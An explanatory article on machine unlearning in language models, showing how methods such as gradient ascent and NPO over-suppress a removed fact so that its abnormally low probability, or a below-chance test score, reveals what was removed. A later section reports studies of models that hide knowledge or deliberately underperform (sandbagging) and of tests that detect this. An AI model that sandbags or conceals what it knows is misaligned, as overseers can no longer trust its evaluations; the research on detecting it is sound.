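# How over-suppressed knowledge in language models can reveal what was removed

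## Background: how knowledge is removed from a language model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Since around 2016, engineers and policymakers have looked to it as a way to honour the European "right to be forgotten". Researchers have since extended it to large language models, where the targets include private facts, copyrighted text and knowledge useful for making weapons. Unlearning steers a model away from the unwanted material, but it can also make an answer's probability unnaturally low, which may show an outsider that something was removed, and sometimes what it was.

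Much of the research uses fictitious people. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, based on set attributes such as birthplace, year of birth and genre. They then trained smaller models on these questions and answers. Because the authors are fictitious, the researchers know exactly where a model's information about them came from. One invented author, Nikolai Abilov, was born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 7 February 1952. Removing his birthplace from a model is about the simplest case of removing knowledge.

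### Logits, probabilities and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words that could follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

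Since the probabilities must add up to one, lowering one of them raises at least one other. Cutting the logit of "all" to −0.5 in the toy example lowers its probability to 0.13 and raises that of "the" to 0.51, even though the logit of "the" stays the same. Likewise, if a developer lowers the probability of "Astana" in the Abilov example, the probability of something else must rise, whether that is another city, the first word of a refusal or nonsense.

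Loss measures how badly a model predicted the token that actually came next, and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In an invented example that treats the city as a single token, a model trained on Abilov's biography gives "Astana" a probability of 0.9 after the words "Nikolai Abilov was born in", for a loss of about 0.1. A model without that training gives it 0.05, for a loss of about 3. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token over a text. The two models have perplexities of about 1.1 and 20 on the city, and a perplexity of 20 means roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons work best between models that split it the same way.

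Training adjusts the model's weights (or parameters), the numbers that determine its output, in small steps so that the average loss falls. Developers first train the model on enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller collection chosen for some purpose.

The average loss over a sentence can look ordinary, though, even when the loss on the word that carries the fact is unusual. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) distinguishes the tokens that carry a fact, such as names and dates, from the structural ones that a model would produce anyway. In the sentence about Abilov, only the last word, "Astana", carries the birthplace, since "was born in" could follow any author's name.

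### Why developers remove knowledge

Privacy is the oldest reason for removing knowledge from a model. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand, with exceptions, that companies delete their personal data, and California has a comparable law. Machine-learning researchers often take Article 17 to cover models trained on the data too, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still in dispute. Enforcement is also unsettled. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but the decision was overturned after a court challenge, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026).

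*MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), lists three expectations that a person has when asking for a record to be deleted. The model should not reproduce the record word for word, it should not be able to answer questions about the record, and nobody should be able to detect that the record was ever in the training data. The third is the most demanding. If a hospital trains a diagnostic model on the records of people with a certain disease, anyone who can tell that a particular patient's record was in the training data learns the patient's diagnosis without reading the record.

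American copyright law, by contrast, protects the expression in a work but not its facts or ideas, so it would not cover Abilov's birthplace but might cover a paragraph of his biography. The main concern is outputs that are "substantially similar" to the original, a standard that courts apply by judgement and no program can compute. Deleting the work from the training data does not guarantee compliance. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those images include people's personal photographs of him.

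When the information is dangerous, developers want the model to be unable to help someone build a weapon, but there is rarely a list of documents whose deletion would achieve this. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. In practice, researchers choose a collection of texts to represent the hazardous field, then test the model with multiple-choice questions. They usually use the WMDP question set, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and count a lower score as success.

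### The data sets and the retrained reference model

To test whether a removal worked, researchers divide their data into three sets. The forget set holds the data to be removed, and the retain set holds the training data that the model should keep. The held-out set contains similar data that the model never trained on. For example, Abilov belongs to a forget set, and Adwoa Ampomah, another invented author, belongs to the matching retain set. A third author, invented in the same way but kept out of training, would be held-out data.

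*TOFU* has forget sets of 2, 10 or 20 authors, which make 40, 200 or 400 question-and-answer pairs, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) still uses the same splits. Lee and colleagues used real text instead. One of their collections contains the Harry Potter books, and the other contains BBC news articles collected after August 2023, which they divided at random into forget, retain and held-out sets. Because the division is random, forgotten and held-out articles differ, on average, only in what the developers did with them, so a systematic difference in the model's behaviour must come from the training or from the removal.

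The standard for success is a reference model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should apply only to methods that aim to match this model, and that many tasks now labelled unlearning are something else, such as suppression, editing or refusal. Training involves chance, so the formal definition requires the distribution of models that a removal procedure might produce to match the distribution that retraining might produce, either exactly or within a stated tolerance.

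Retraining the largest models is usually too expensive, so researchers work with small models or with data that makes the reference model easy to train. For example, Maini and colleagues could fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model on only the retained authors, because the forgotten authors were not in its earlier training data.

A model retrained without the data to be forgotten can still answer questions about that data by making things up. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, reports a test in which one prompt asked a retrained model to name both the author born in Astana on Abilov's birthday and the one born in Accra on Ampomah's. The model named Ampomah correctly but made up a wrong answer for Abilov, without refusing or breaking down. Such a model may also give the true answer a probability above zero. Maini and colleagues had told GPT-4 to choose names that fitted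 the author's place of birth, so a model with no training on Nikolai Abilov might reasonably lean towards Kazakhstan because of his name.

A model retrained without the data is an imperfect reference. Two models trained on the same data can respond quite differently to the same prompt, and Maini and colleagues warn that retraining with a different random seed can change the probabilities on the forget set. A single retrained model is therefore only one example of how a model that never saw the data might behave. Sometimes no reference can be made because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the request may be to remove a fact or skill that came from records nobody can identify.

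### The main treatments

Because retraining is so expensive, developers usually adjust the finished model instead. The crudest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. As a result, the model assigns less and less probability to "Astana" after Abilov's name. Developers often combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage elsewhere.

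*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) presents negative preference optimization (NPO) as a drop-in fix for the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause. NPO treats the forget set as bad answers, with no good answers alongside, and lowers their probability relative to the original model. Its updates weaken as the probability falls, which is why *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes NPO as a stabilised form of gradient ascent.

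RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) targets the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network between input and output, rather than its answers. Training steers the activations in random directions on text from the field to be removed and keeps them close to their original values on harmless text.

Refusal-based removal trains the model to decline to answer or say it doesn't know. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions about the authors it was meant to forget, each paired with one of a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer". This teaches the model a different reply without directly penalising the original answer.

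Safety fine-tuning resembles this but is broader, and it is a normal part of building a chatbot. People compare two possible replies to a request and mark one as acceptable, and further training makes similar replies more likely. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the request is for help embezzling money, and the accepted reply declines. The training targets a kind of request rather than a list of facts, and the model may well keep the knowledge. Xu and colleagues state that refusal alone does not establish that knowledge has been removed.

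None of these five treatments aims to reproduce the retrained model. Each moves the model away from its old behaviour, or towards a scripted reply, without checking how a model that never had the training would behave. They can therefore suppress the knowledge too little or too much. In one example of too little suppression, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested six methods and recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by changing only the prompt.

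### What an observer can see and ask

The basic tool for detecting either result is membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether an item belonged to a given set. Originally, the set was the training data and the signal was the loss. Models usually predict text from their training data better than fresh text of the same kind, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the item. Researchers score the method by how often it ranks a training item above a fresh one, and a score of one half is no better than chance. When a model has been retrained without the forgotten items, the score for distinguishing them from held-out items should be about one half, unless the two sets differed to begin with. The same reasoning applies to identifying items in the forget set, except that the sign may then be a loss that is too high.

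How much of this an observer can do depends on their access to the model. An observer with text-only access sees only the model's replies. They can roughly estimate the probabilities of different answers by asking the same question many times, but the estimate is poor for rare answers, because a city with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 tries. They also cannot easily distinguish a changed model from an unchanged one behind a filter that blocks certain outputs.

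With probability access, the observer also sees token probabilities. If the service reports them for any text the observer supplies, the observer can compute the loss on "Astana" without the model having to generate the word. If the service reports only the few most likely tokens, the observer learns much less, because an over-suppressed answer will not be among them. Weight access means having the model's parameters, as anyone who downloads an openly released model does. The observer can then compute every logit, inspect the activations and train the model further. The developer can no longer rely on an output filter, because anyone running the model can leave the filter out.

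An observer who suspects a removal can ask three separate questions. The first is whether someone has altered the model, which the observer investigates by comparing it with ordinary models of its kind. The second is which item they removed. In Abilov's case, the observer compares him with other authors to see whether the model responds abnormally to questions about his birthplace. The third is what the removed item said. Here the observer already suspects that Abilov's birthplace is missing, and looks for a city with an abnormal probability compared with other cities.

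Learning that something was removed from a model may harm nobody, since the developer might announce it. Learning whose record a hospital removed from its model can seriously harm that patient, even if the contents of the record stay hidden. With dangerous knowledge, the risk lies mostly in recovering the contents, since everyone can guess that a developer has tried to remove virology. How hard that is depends partly on the form of the answer. An observer can look for a birthplace by trying cities from a list one by one, but no such list exists for a page of laboratory instructions.

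## When a probability is too low

An observer can judge whether a removal has gone too far by comparing the treated model with a retrained reference model, which never learned the item. Over-suppression means that the treated model gives the item a lower probability than retrained models do, or responds to it in some other way that they do not. Incomplete removal is the opposite error, where the treated model gives the item a higher probability than retrained models do.

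Retraining with a different random seed changes the probabilities somewhat, so the standard for comparison is a range. For a removed answer, let *d* be the logarithm of its probability in the treated model minus the average logarithm of its probability in several retrained models. If *d* is within the usual range of differences between retrained models, the result looks natural. A *d* far above that range means incomplete removal, and one far below it means over-suppression. Because *d* uses logarithms, halving a probability changes it by the same amount whether the probability started at 0.04 or 0.0004.

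The natural level is often well above zero. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained on the invented authors in *TOFU*, except those in the forget set. The model still correctly answered a considerable share of the questions about the missing authors, including some that look hard to guess, perhaps because the invented authors resemble one another. A treated model that got all of those questions wrong would do worse on them than a model that had never seen the answers.

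Averages can hide both errors. If a removal leaves half the forgotten answers ten times too likely and the other half ten times too unlikely, the average of *d* is exactly zero even though every answer is abnormal.

### Abilov's birthplace in numbers

The invented figures below show the probability of four Kazakh cities after the words "Nikolai Abilov was born in". The true answer is Astana.

| City | Before removal | Retrained model | Over-suppressed model |
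|---|---|---|---|
| Astana | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.000000001 |
| Almaty | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Karaganda | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Shymkent | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The retrained model treats Astana as one plausible city among several. The over-suppressed model gives it a probability of one in a billion, which is 40 million times too low. The loss on "Astana" is 0.1 before removal, 3.2 in the retrained model and 20.7 in the over-suppressed one, so the removal raised the loss by more than 20 when an increase of about 3 was enough.

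A probability of one in a billion is ordinary for a token. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and the 1,000 most likely continuations share 99.99% of the probability. The other 99,000 tokens, including punctuation marks, scraps of computer code and pieces of words in other languages, share the remaining 0.01%, or about one in a billion each. Almost the whole vocabulary has a very low probability at every step, so a low rank among all tokens is weak evidence of suppression. It would be strange, however, for the capital of Kazakhstan to rank that low while two other Kazakh cities, Almaty and Karaganda, rank near the top.

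Astana must therefore be compared with answers that would be about as probable in a model trained without any information about Abilov. Logits make this easy, because the difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, regardless of the other tokens' logits. Astana's logit is 0.2 below Almaty's in the retrained model, but almost 18 below it in the over-suppressed model.

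Some gaps in probability between plausible answers have causes other than suppression. Astana was called Akmolinsk in 1952, when Abilov was born, so a model given that date may assign the modern name a lower probability. A city's name may also be rare in the training text or split into unusual tokens. These causes could easily make a city several times less likely than other plausible answers, but they would hardly explain a factor of 40 million.

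Even an observer who sees only the model's replies could notice that Astana is missing. At a probability of 0.04, Astana should appear about eight times in 200 answers, and the chance that it never appears is roughly 1 in 3,500. But the observer couldn't tell from the count how far below 0.04 the probability has fallen.

Over-suppression reveals the answer because the true answer determines which one gets suppressed. If Abilov had been born in Almaty, the same treatment would have made Almaty the least likely answer. Deeb and Roger base a test of removal on this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a method has removed the answer (1948), the weights should be the same, apart from the randomness of training, as if the answer had been 1949. A model that avoids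 "1948" therefore fails the test, as does one that repeats it.

### The Streisand effect

Researchers first described the problem in image classifiers. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, named it the "Streisand effect" after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. They trained a small network on each of two ten-class image collections, Lacuna-10 (faces of ten celebrities) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They then tried to make each network forget 100 images from a single class, and compared the results with a network retrained without those images.

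The retrained networks misclassified 15.3% of the forgotten Lacuna-10 images and 19.3% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images. They got most of the forgotten images right because they had learned the class from its other images. Their error on ordinary test images was a little lower, at 10.3% and 14.6%.

One removal method disabled the network's output for the class to be forgotten. This raised the error on the forgotten images to 100%, which is five to seven times the natural rate, even though it looks like perfect forgetting. With a ResNet, a different type of network, retraining gave an error of 29.0% on Lacuna-10 and 25.2% on CIFAR-10, while disabling the output again gave 100%.

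When Golatkar and colleagues removed every image of the class instead of only 100, the retrained networks also misclassified all of them, because a network does not learn to predict a class it was never trained on. Whether an error of 100% is right therefore depends on what the developers removed and what they left in the training data.

The name "Streisand effect" refers to a subtler sign in the network's confidence. The researchers measured confidence by the entropy of the output, which is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one class and highest when the probability is spread evenly over all ten. The original network was very confident about the images it was supposed to forget, and the retrained network was less so. Another removal method gave the forgotten images random labels and trained the network on those. Afterwards, the entropies for these images clustered around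 the value for an even guess among the ten classes, which made the images stand out because a network that had never seen them did not show this pattern.

This kind of trace may not show up in an error count. In the tests with 100 images, networks trained on random labels misclassified only 6.0% of the forgotten images on Lacuna-10 and none on CIFAR-10. The retrained networks had higher error rates, so error rates alone would suggest that too little had been removed. The definition of over-suppression therefore has to include abnormal responses other than a low probability.

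The same researchers made the standard explicitly two-sided in *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020). They built an attack that uses the entropy of a network's output to guess whether the network was trained on an image, and counted how often it classified the forgotten images as training data. A rate above that of a network retrained without those images means the removal is incomplete, while a lower rate may indicate the Streisand effect. By this measure, a method they had proposed in 2019, which adds noise to the weights, sometimes pushed the rate too low.

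These experiments used small networks with five or ten possible answers, and each result is an average over three training runs. Although the numbers do not apply to language models, the reasoning does, because it requires only a retrained model for comparison.

### When the lowest possible probability is the goal

Whether over-suppression is a fault depends on the reason for the removal. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) argues that when data is removed for privacy, the model's error on that data should be only as high as if the model had been retrained without it, because a noticeably higher error can reveal that someone asked for their data to be deleted. When developers want to remove a harmful bias or outdated information, they may instead want the highest possible error, so that the model never repeats the bad answer.

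Suppose a chatbot has learned a false accusation against a real politician. A model retrained without the source might still occasionally guess the accusation. The politician would presumably prefer a probability of one in a billion and would not mind if researchers could tell that the developer had intervened.

Kurmanji and colleagues measured how much this harms privacy. Their method, SCRUB, pushes a network's outputs away from the original network's on the data to be forgotten and keeps them close on the data to be kept. They then trained an attacker to distinguish forgotten images from images the network had never seen, using only the network's loss on each image. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. For a ResNet that had to forget some of the CIFAR-10 images in one class, SCRUB made the forgotten images easier to identify, raising the attacker's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The attacker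 was 54.0% accurate on a network retrained without those images. Returning to an earlier point in the SCRUB training lowered the 78.0% figure to 58.7%.

SCRUB on its own did not overshoot in the three other CIFAR-10 settings tested, where the attacker's accuracy stayed between 52% and 54.3%. The researchers expect the problem mainly when the forget set is a small part of a class, because the network can still recognise the class from the remaining images, so the natural error is low. Many privacy requests to language models are similar, since they concern one person among many of the same kind.

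### Hidden outputs and collateral damage

Over-suppression changes the probabilities that the model computes. A filter that blocks the word "Astana" in answers about Abilov can look the same from the outside, but the model still gives the city a probability of 0.90. Golatkar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that hiding an output in this way is "not proper forgetting", because the information stays in the weights.

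A model can also hide an answer without any filter if its instructions or training lead it to answer wrongly on purpose. To tell this apart from removal, Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic method, the Concealed Information Test. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto first uses multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly to learn how its activations at correct options differ from those at wrong ones. The adapted test then reads the activations at each option of another question and picks the option that looks most like a correct answer.

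In a model trained to hide its knowledge, this method found the right answer to 85% of the questions whose answers were hidden, compared with 30% of those the model had never been able to answer. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, the rate fell to about the level for unknown questions. The test requires access to the weights, and a developer could train a model to defeat it. It also doesn't show whether further training could bring the knowledge back, which Dingeto accepts is sometimes possible.

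Removal can also damage knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. A model that has forgotten Abilov may start making mistakes about Adwoa Ampomah, or about the capital of Kazakhstan. Some researchers call this "over-unlearning", a term easily confused with over-suppression. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, use it for worse performance on retained images that resemble the forgotten class. A network can keep a high average accuracy on retained images and still do much worse on the few per cent closest to the forgotten ones. Ha, Park and Yoon measure the damage by altering the forgotten images slightly, so that they move towards the boundary with other classes, and comparing the network's predictions for the altered images before and after the removal.

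Their remedy protects the neighbouring classes while driving the probability of the forgotten class to zero. Since they remove whole classes, a retrained model would also give a probability close to zero. If they had removed only a few images from a class, the same remedy would have prevented what they call over-unlearning but caused over-suppression. *Leak@k* (2025) uses "over-unlearning" differently, to describe a language model that often produces gibberish after NPO treatment.

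Damage to retained knowledge can help an observer, because the errors cluster around whatever the developer removed. This is a separate problem from over-suppression, and checking the removed item's own probability distinguishes the two. If the model gives Astana a probability of 0.04 for Abilov but gets facts about Ampomah wrong, the removal has damaged retained knowledge without over-suppressing anything.

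### Scores below chance

Multiple-choice tests offer a simpler standard, because the score expected from guessing can be calculated. On 400 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 100 right on average. The standard deviation is the square root of 400 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 8.7, so most guessers score between 83 and 117. A score of 60 is more than four and a half standard deviations below the average, and a guesser would score that low less than once in a million attempts. A test-taker who does so almost certainly has some information about which answers are right.

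An observer who crosses out the answer the model chose and guesses among the other three will get a third of the 340 questions the model got wrong, or about 113 out of 400. That is only 13 more than blind guessing would get, but the extra 13 come from a model that is supposed to have forgotten the subject. An observer who can see the probabilities of all four options may learn more by checking whether the correct one tends to have the lowest probability.

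Researchers usually count a lower WMDP score as success without accounting for this. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats lower accuracy as stronger unlearning, and so does *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), although the latter mentions that guessing would give 25%. Under this rule, a model with 60 right answers ranks above one with 100. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) instead aims for 25% on WMDP and aims to match a retrained model on several other benchmarks.

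Psychologists have long used scores below chance to test people who claim to have lost their memory. As *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* (2019) explains, an examiner can ask a defendant about details of the crime and offer one true and one false answer to each question. Someone with real amnesia has to guess and gets about half the questions right. Someone who is pretending tends to pick wrong answers on purpose and may get far fewer than half right.

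The forced choice test rarely misclassifies honest people, but it misses many liars. In *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment*, Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues (2024) asked 277 students to pretend they did not attend their own college, then gave them 46 questions about it with two options each. Guessing would give 23 right answers on average. They counted 16 or fewer as a sign of lying, a threshold that clears about 95% of honest people, and the test caught 31% of the students. It caught 40% to 60% of liars in earlier laboratory studies, according to Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*. Almost half of the people who feign ignorance in such studies deliberately mix right and wrong answers, which puts their scores close to chance. A score near chance is therefore weak evidence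 that someone lacks the knowledge, even though a score far below chance is good evidence that they have it.

These tests also depend on fair questions. If one option sounds better, people who know nothing will choose it, and may score well above or below half. Ashkenazi and colleagues tested their questions on 20 people from outside the college and kept only those that 30% to 70% of them answered correctly. The Test of Memory Malingering bases its standard on patients with real memory disorders instead of on guessing. Examinees see 50 drawings and later have to recognise each one in a pair. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers, but these patients do well on the test, so examiners treat any score below 45 as suspicious, as *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (2018) reports. Comparing a treated model with a retrained one follows the same principle, because the retrained model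 is a genuine case of not knowing the material.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the guessing standard to three small language models, using ten-option questions on which guessing scores 10%. When told to underperform deliberately, none of the models scored significantly below chance in any of four subjects, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, changed its answers, but mostly by favouring options E and F. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

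When Cacioli told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, two of them scored well below chance in most subjects, and one scored 2.4% in economics. These two could use what they knew to avoid the right answer, but a general instruction to do badly did not make them use it that way. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), shuffled the options to check whether the models were choosing by position or by content, and again found that they favoured certain positions.

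All of these models were following instructions, whereas unlearning changes the weights. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of the true text, so it could produce the kind of avoidance that the instruction to underperform did not. A low score can still come from a preference for one answer position, because a model that always answers A will score 60 out of 400 without knowing anything if A is correct only 60 times. An evaluator can rule this out by shuffling the options and asking again.

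The test is also uninformative if the model can decline to answer. When *Leak@k* added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to the WMDP biology questions, a model treated with NPO chose it 94.2% of the time, up from 12.4% before treatment. It could have answered at most 5.9% of the questions correctly, but because it declined so often, a score that low does not show that it was avoiding the correct answers.

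Even with shuffled options and no way to decline, 25% may be the wrong standard for WMDP. Some answers can be guessed from their length. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 21 cybersecurity questions on which a model's accuracy rose again when researchers tried to undo its unlearning. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. Other questions are harmless, in that a model could answer them without dangerous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) classified 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions as harmless. If a model guesses on the dangerous questions and keeps its original accuracy of 58% on the harmless ones, it will score about 30% overall, or 120 out of 400. A score of 100 would then be more than two standard deviations below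 the expected score, even though blind guessing on every question would give 100 on average.

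## Why training to forget overshoots

Most unlearning methods lower the probability of a removed answer without a target for how low it should go. The final probability depends largely on how strongly each training step keeps lowering it once the answer is already unlikely.

### Gradient ascent

Suppose a training step could change the logits directly. Ordinary training on the sentence "Nikolai Abilov was born in Astana" raises the logit of "Astana" by *s*(1 − *p*), where *s* is the step size and *p* is the current probability of "Astana". It lowers every other token's logit by *s* times that token's probability. The increase for "Astana" is 0.8*s* when *p* is 0.2 but only 0.01*s* when *p* is 0.99, so learning slows as the model learns the answer.

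Gradient ascent reverses the signs. The logit of "Astana" now falls by *s*(1 − *p*), and every rival's logit rises by *s* times its own probability. The decrease is small while the model is still confident, and approaches *s* as *p* approaches zero. The loss, −log *p*, has no upper limit, so lowering *p* always counts as an improvement. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) attributes gradient ascent's tendency to produce gibberish to this missing limit, and finds gibberish even when the developer also trains on the retain set.

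Ordinary training has a stopping point because different texts push in different directions. If "Astana" follows a certain kind of phrase in 4% of the training texts, those texts push its logit up by *s*(1 − *p*) and the other 96% push it down by *sp*, where *p* is the model's current probability for "Astana" and *s* is the step size. On average, the pushes cancel when *p* is 0.04. Training toward a fixed set of probabilities also has a stopping point. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) shows that the push on each logit then equals the gap between the current probability and the target, so it vanishes when the model reaches the target. Gradient ascent on the forget set has no such stopping point because it pushes in only one direction.

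In the invented example below, five Kazakh cities are the only possible answers. The step size is 5, far larger than in practice, so that a few steps are enough. A model that had never learned about Abilov might give each city a probability of about 0.2.

| | Fall in Astana's logit | Astana | Almaty | Karaganda | Shymkent | Pavlodar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
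| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.096 | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Step 3 | 2.2 | 0.048 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Step 4 | 4.8 | 0.000013 | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

The first step lowers Astana's logit by 5 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.5, and the fourth lowers it by 5 × (1 − 0.048), or about 4.8. Astana's probability passes its natural level of 0.2 during the third step. After the fourth it is about 15,000 times too low, and a fifth step would take it below one in a billion. Smaller steps would lower the probability more gradually but would not prevent this, because at 0.2 the push would still be eight times as strong as at the start. To stop at 0.2, the developer would have to know the natural level from some other source.

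*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, stresses that gradient ascent is not the inverse of the original training. For a single fact and very small steps, gradient ascent would retrace the path that training took, but it would then continue past the point where training began. In a real model, the training on one fact is also mixed with the training on everything else.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) studied logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, with forget and retain sets that were statistically related. Combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set could leave the classifier further from one trained only on the retain set than it was before unlearning.

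A training step changes the model's weights rather than adjusting the logits directly, so the same update also affects answers to other prompts. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows that gradient ascent can make the final layer's weights grow without limit, and that this growth can spread to earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the wider damage to gradient ascent penalising every token of the forgotten text, including common words that the model needs elsewhere.

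### Where the freed probability goes

In the example, most of the freed probability goes to Almaty, because each rival's logit rises in proportion to its own probability. By the fourth step, Almaty also gains probability from the other rivals. It gains 0.24 in that step, of which at most 0.048 can come from Astana, and most of the rest comes from Karaganda.

This is the "squeezing effect". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves for a single step that the most likely remaining output always gains probability, and that it gains more when the suppressed output is already unlikely. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where training also penalises some outputs. After gradient ascent, a model may therefore give the true answer far too little probability and a wrong answer far too much. A model that had never learned about Abilov would not be expected to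 give Almaty a 99% probability.

When the answer is a whole sentence, the most likely alternatives are often rewordings of the same fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example from *TOFU*, in which one invented author writes her books in English. NPO cut the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English." In the same paper, both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of other answers that were already likely under the original model. The rewordings stayed likely under NPO, while under gradient ascent the model later broke down and answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always".

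### NPO

NPO lowers an answer's probability less forcefully as the answer becomes less likely. For one forgotten answer, its loss is (2/*b*) × log(1 + (*p*/*r*)ᵇ), where *p* is the answer's current probability, *r* is its probability in the original model and *b* is a positive number that the developer chooses. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight of 2*p*ᵇ / (*p*ᵇ + *r*ᵇ). This weight is 1 at the start, when *p* equals *r*, and falls towards zero as *p* does.

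If *b* is small, the weight falls very slowly. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the probability has fallen about 22,000-fold. Then (*p*/*r*)ᵇ is about 0.37 and the weight is about 0.54, so NPO still pushes 54% as hard as gradient ascent would at the same probability. For a one-token answer that started at 0.90, this push is more than five times as strong as NPO's first, because 1 − *p* has risen from 0.1 to almost 1. The probability would have to fall about 10²³-fold before the weight dropped to 1%, compared with 200-fold if *b* were 1.

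The length of the answer also matters, because *p* is the probability of the whole answer. If each token in a 20-token answer loses 39% of its probability, the whole answer becomes 22,000 times less likely. NPO may therefore slow down while each token of a long answer is still quite likely.

Neither the loss nor the weight depends on the retrained model. The loss is lowest when *p* is zero, so NPO slows the overshoot but gives it no natural stopping point. *Negative Preference Optimization* proves that, in a simple logistic model, the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

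The same paper shows the difference on *TOFU*, using a statistical test of how closely the treated model resembles a retrained one. When the model had to forget two authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then moved rapidly away from it. Adding training on the retain set did not prevent this, and the best stopping point varied between cases with no clear pattern. With NPO, the resemblance rose and then levelled off.

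### RMU and refusal training

RMU's stopping point is a set of activations rather than a probability. On text from the field to be removed, the loss is the squared distance ‖*h* − *c**u*‖², where *h* is the list of activations at a chosen layer, *u* is a random direction and *c* is a fixed length. The gradient, 2(*h* − *c**u*), shrinks to zero as the activations approach *c**u*. On harmless text, a second term penalises the squared distance from the original model's activations.

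The network's later layers still turn these activations into logits, but they were trained on ordinary activations, not a random vector. The result might be gibberish, a nearly even spread of probability or a strong preference for an unrelated token, and the loss does not determine which. RMU can therefore make a model's output abnormal across a whole topic. But there is less reason to expect the true answer to stand out from other answers because, as *Leak@k* notes, RMU works on internal representations and does not use the correct tokens as labels.

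*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* reports WMDP scores of 29% for biology and 27% for cybersecurity after RMU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set gave 27% and 28%, so neither method pushed scores below chance. A likely reason is that developers train on texts about the field, not on the lettered answers, and making a text less likely does not directly make the letter of the correct option less likely.

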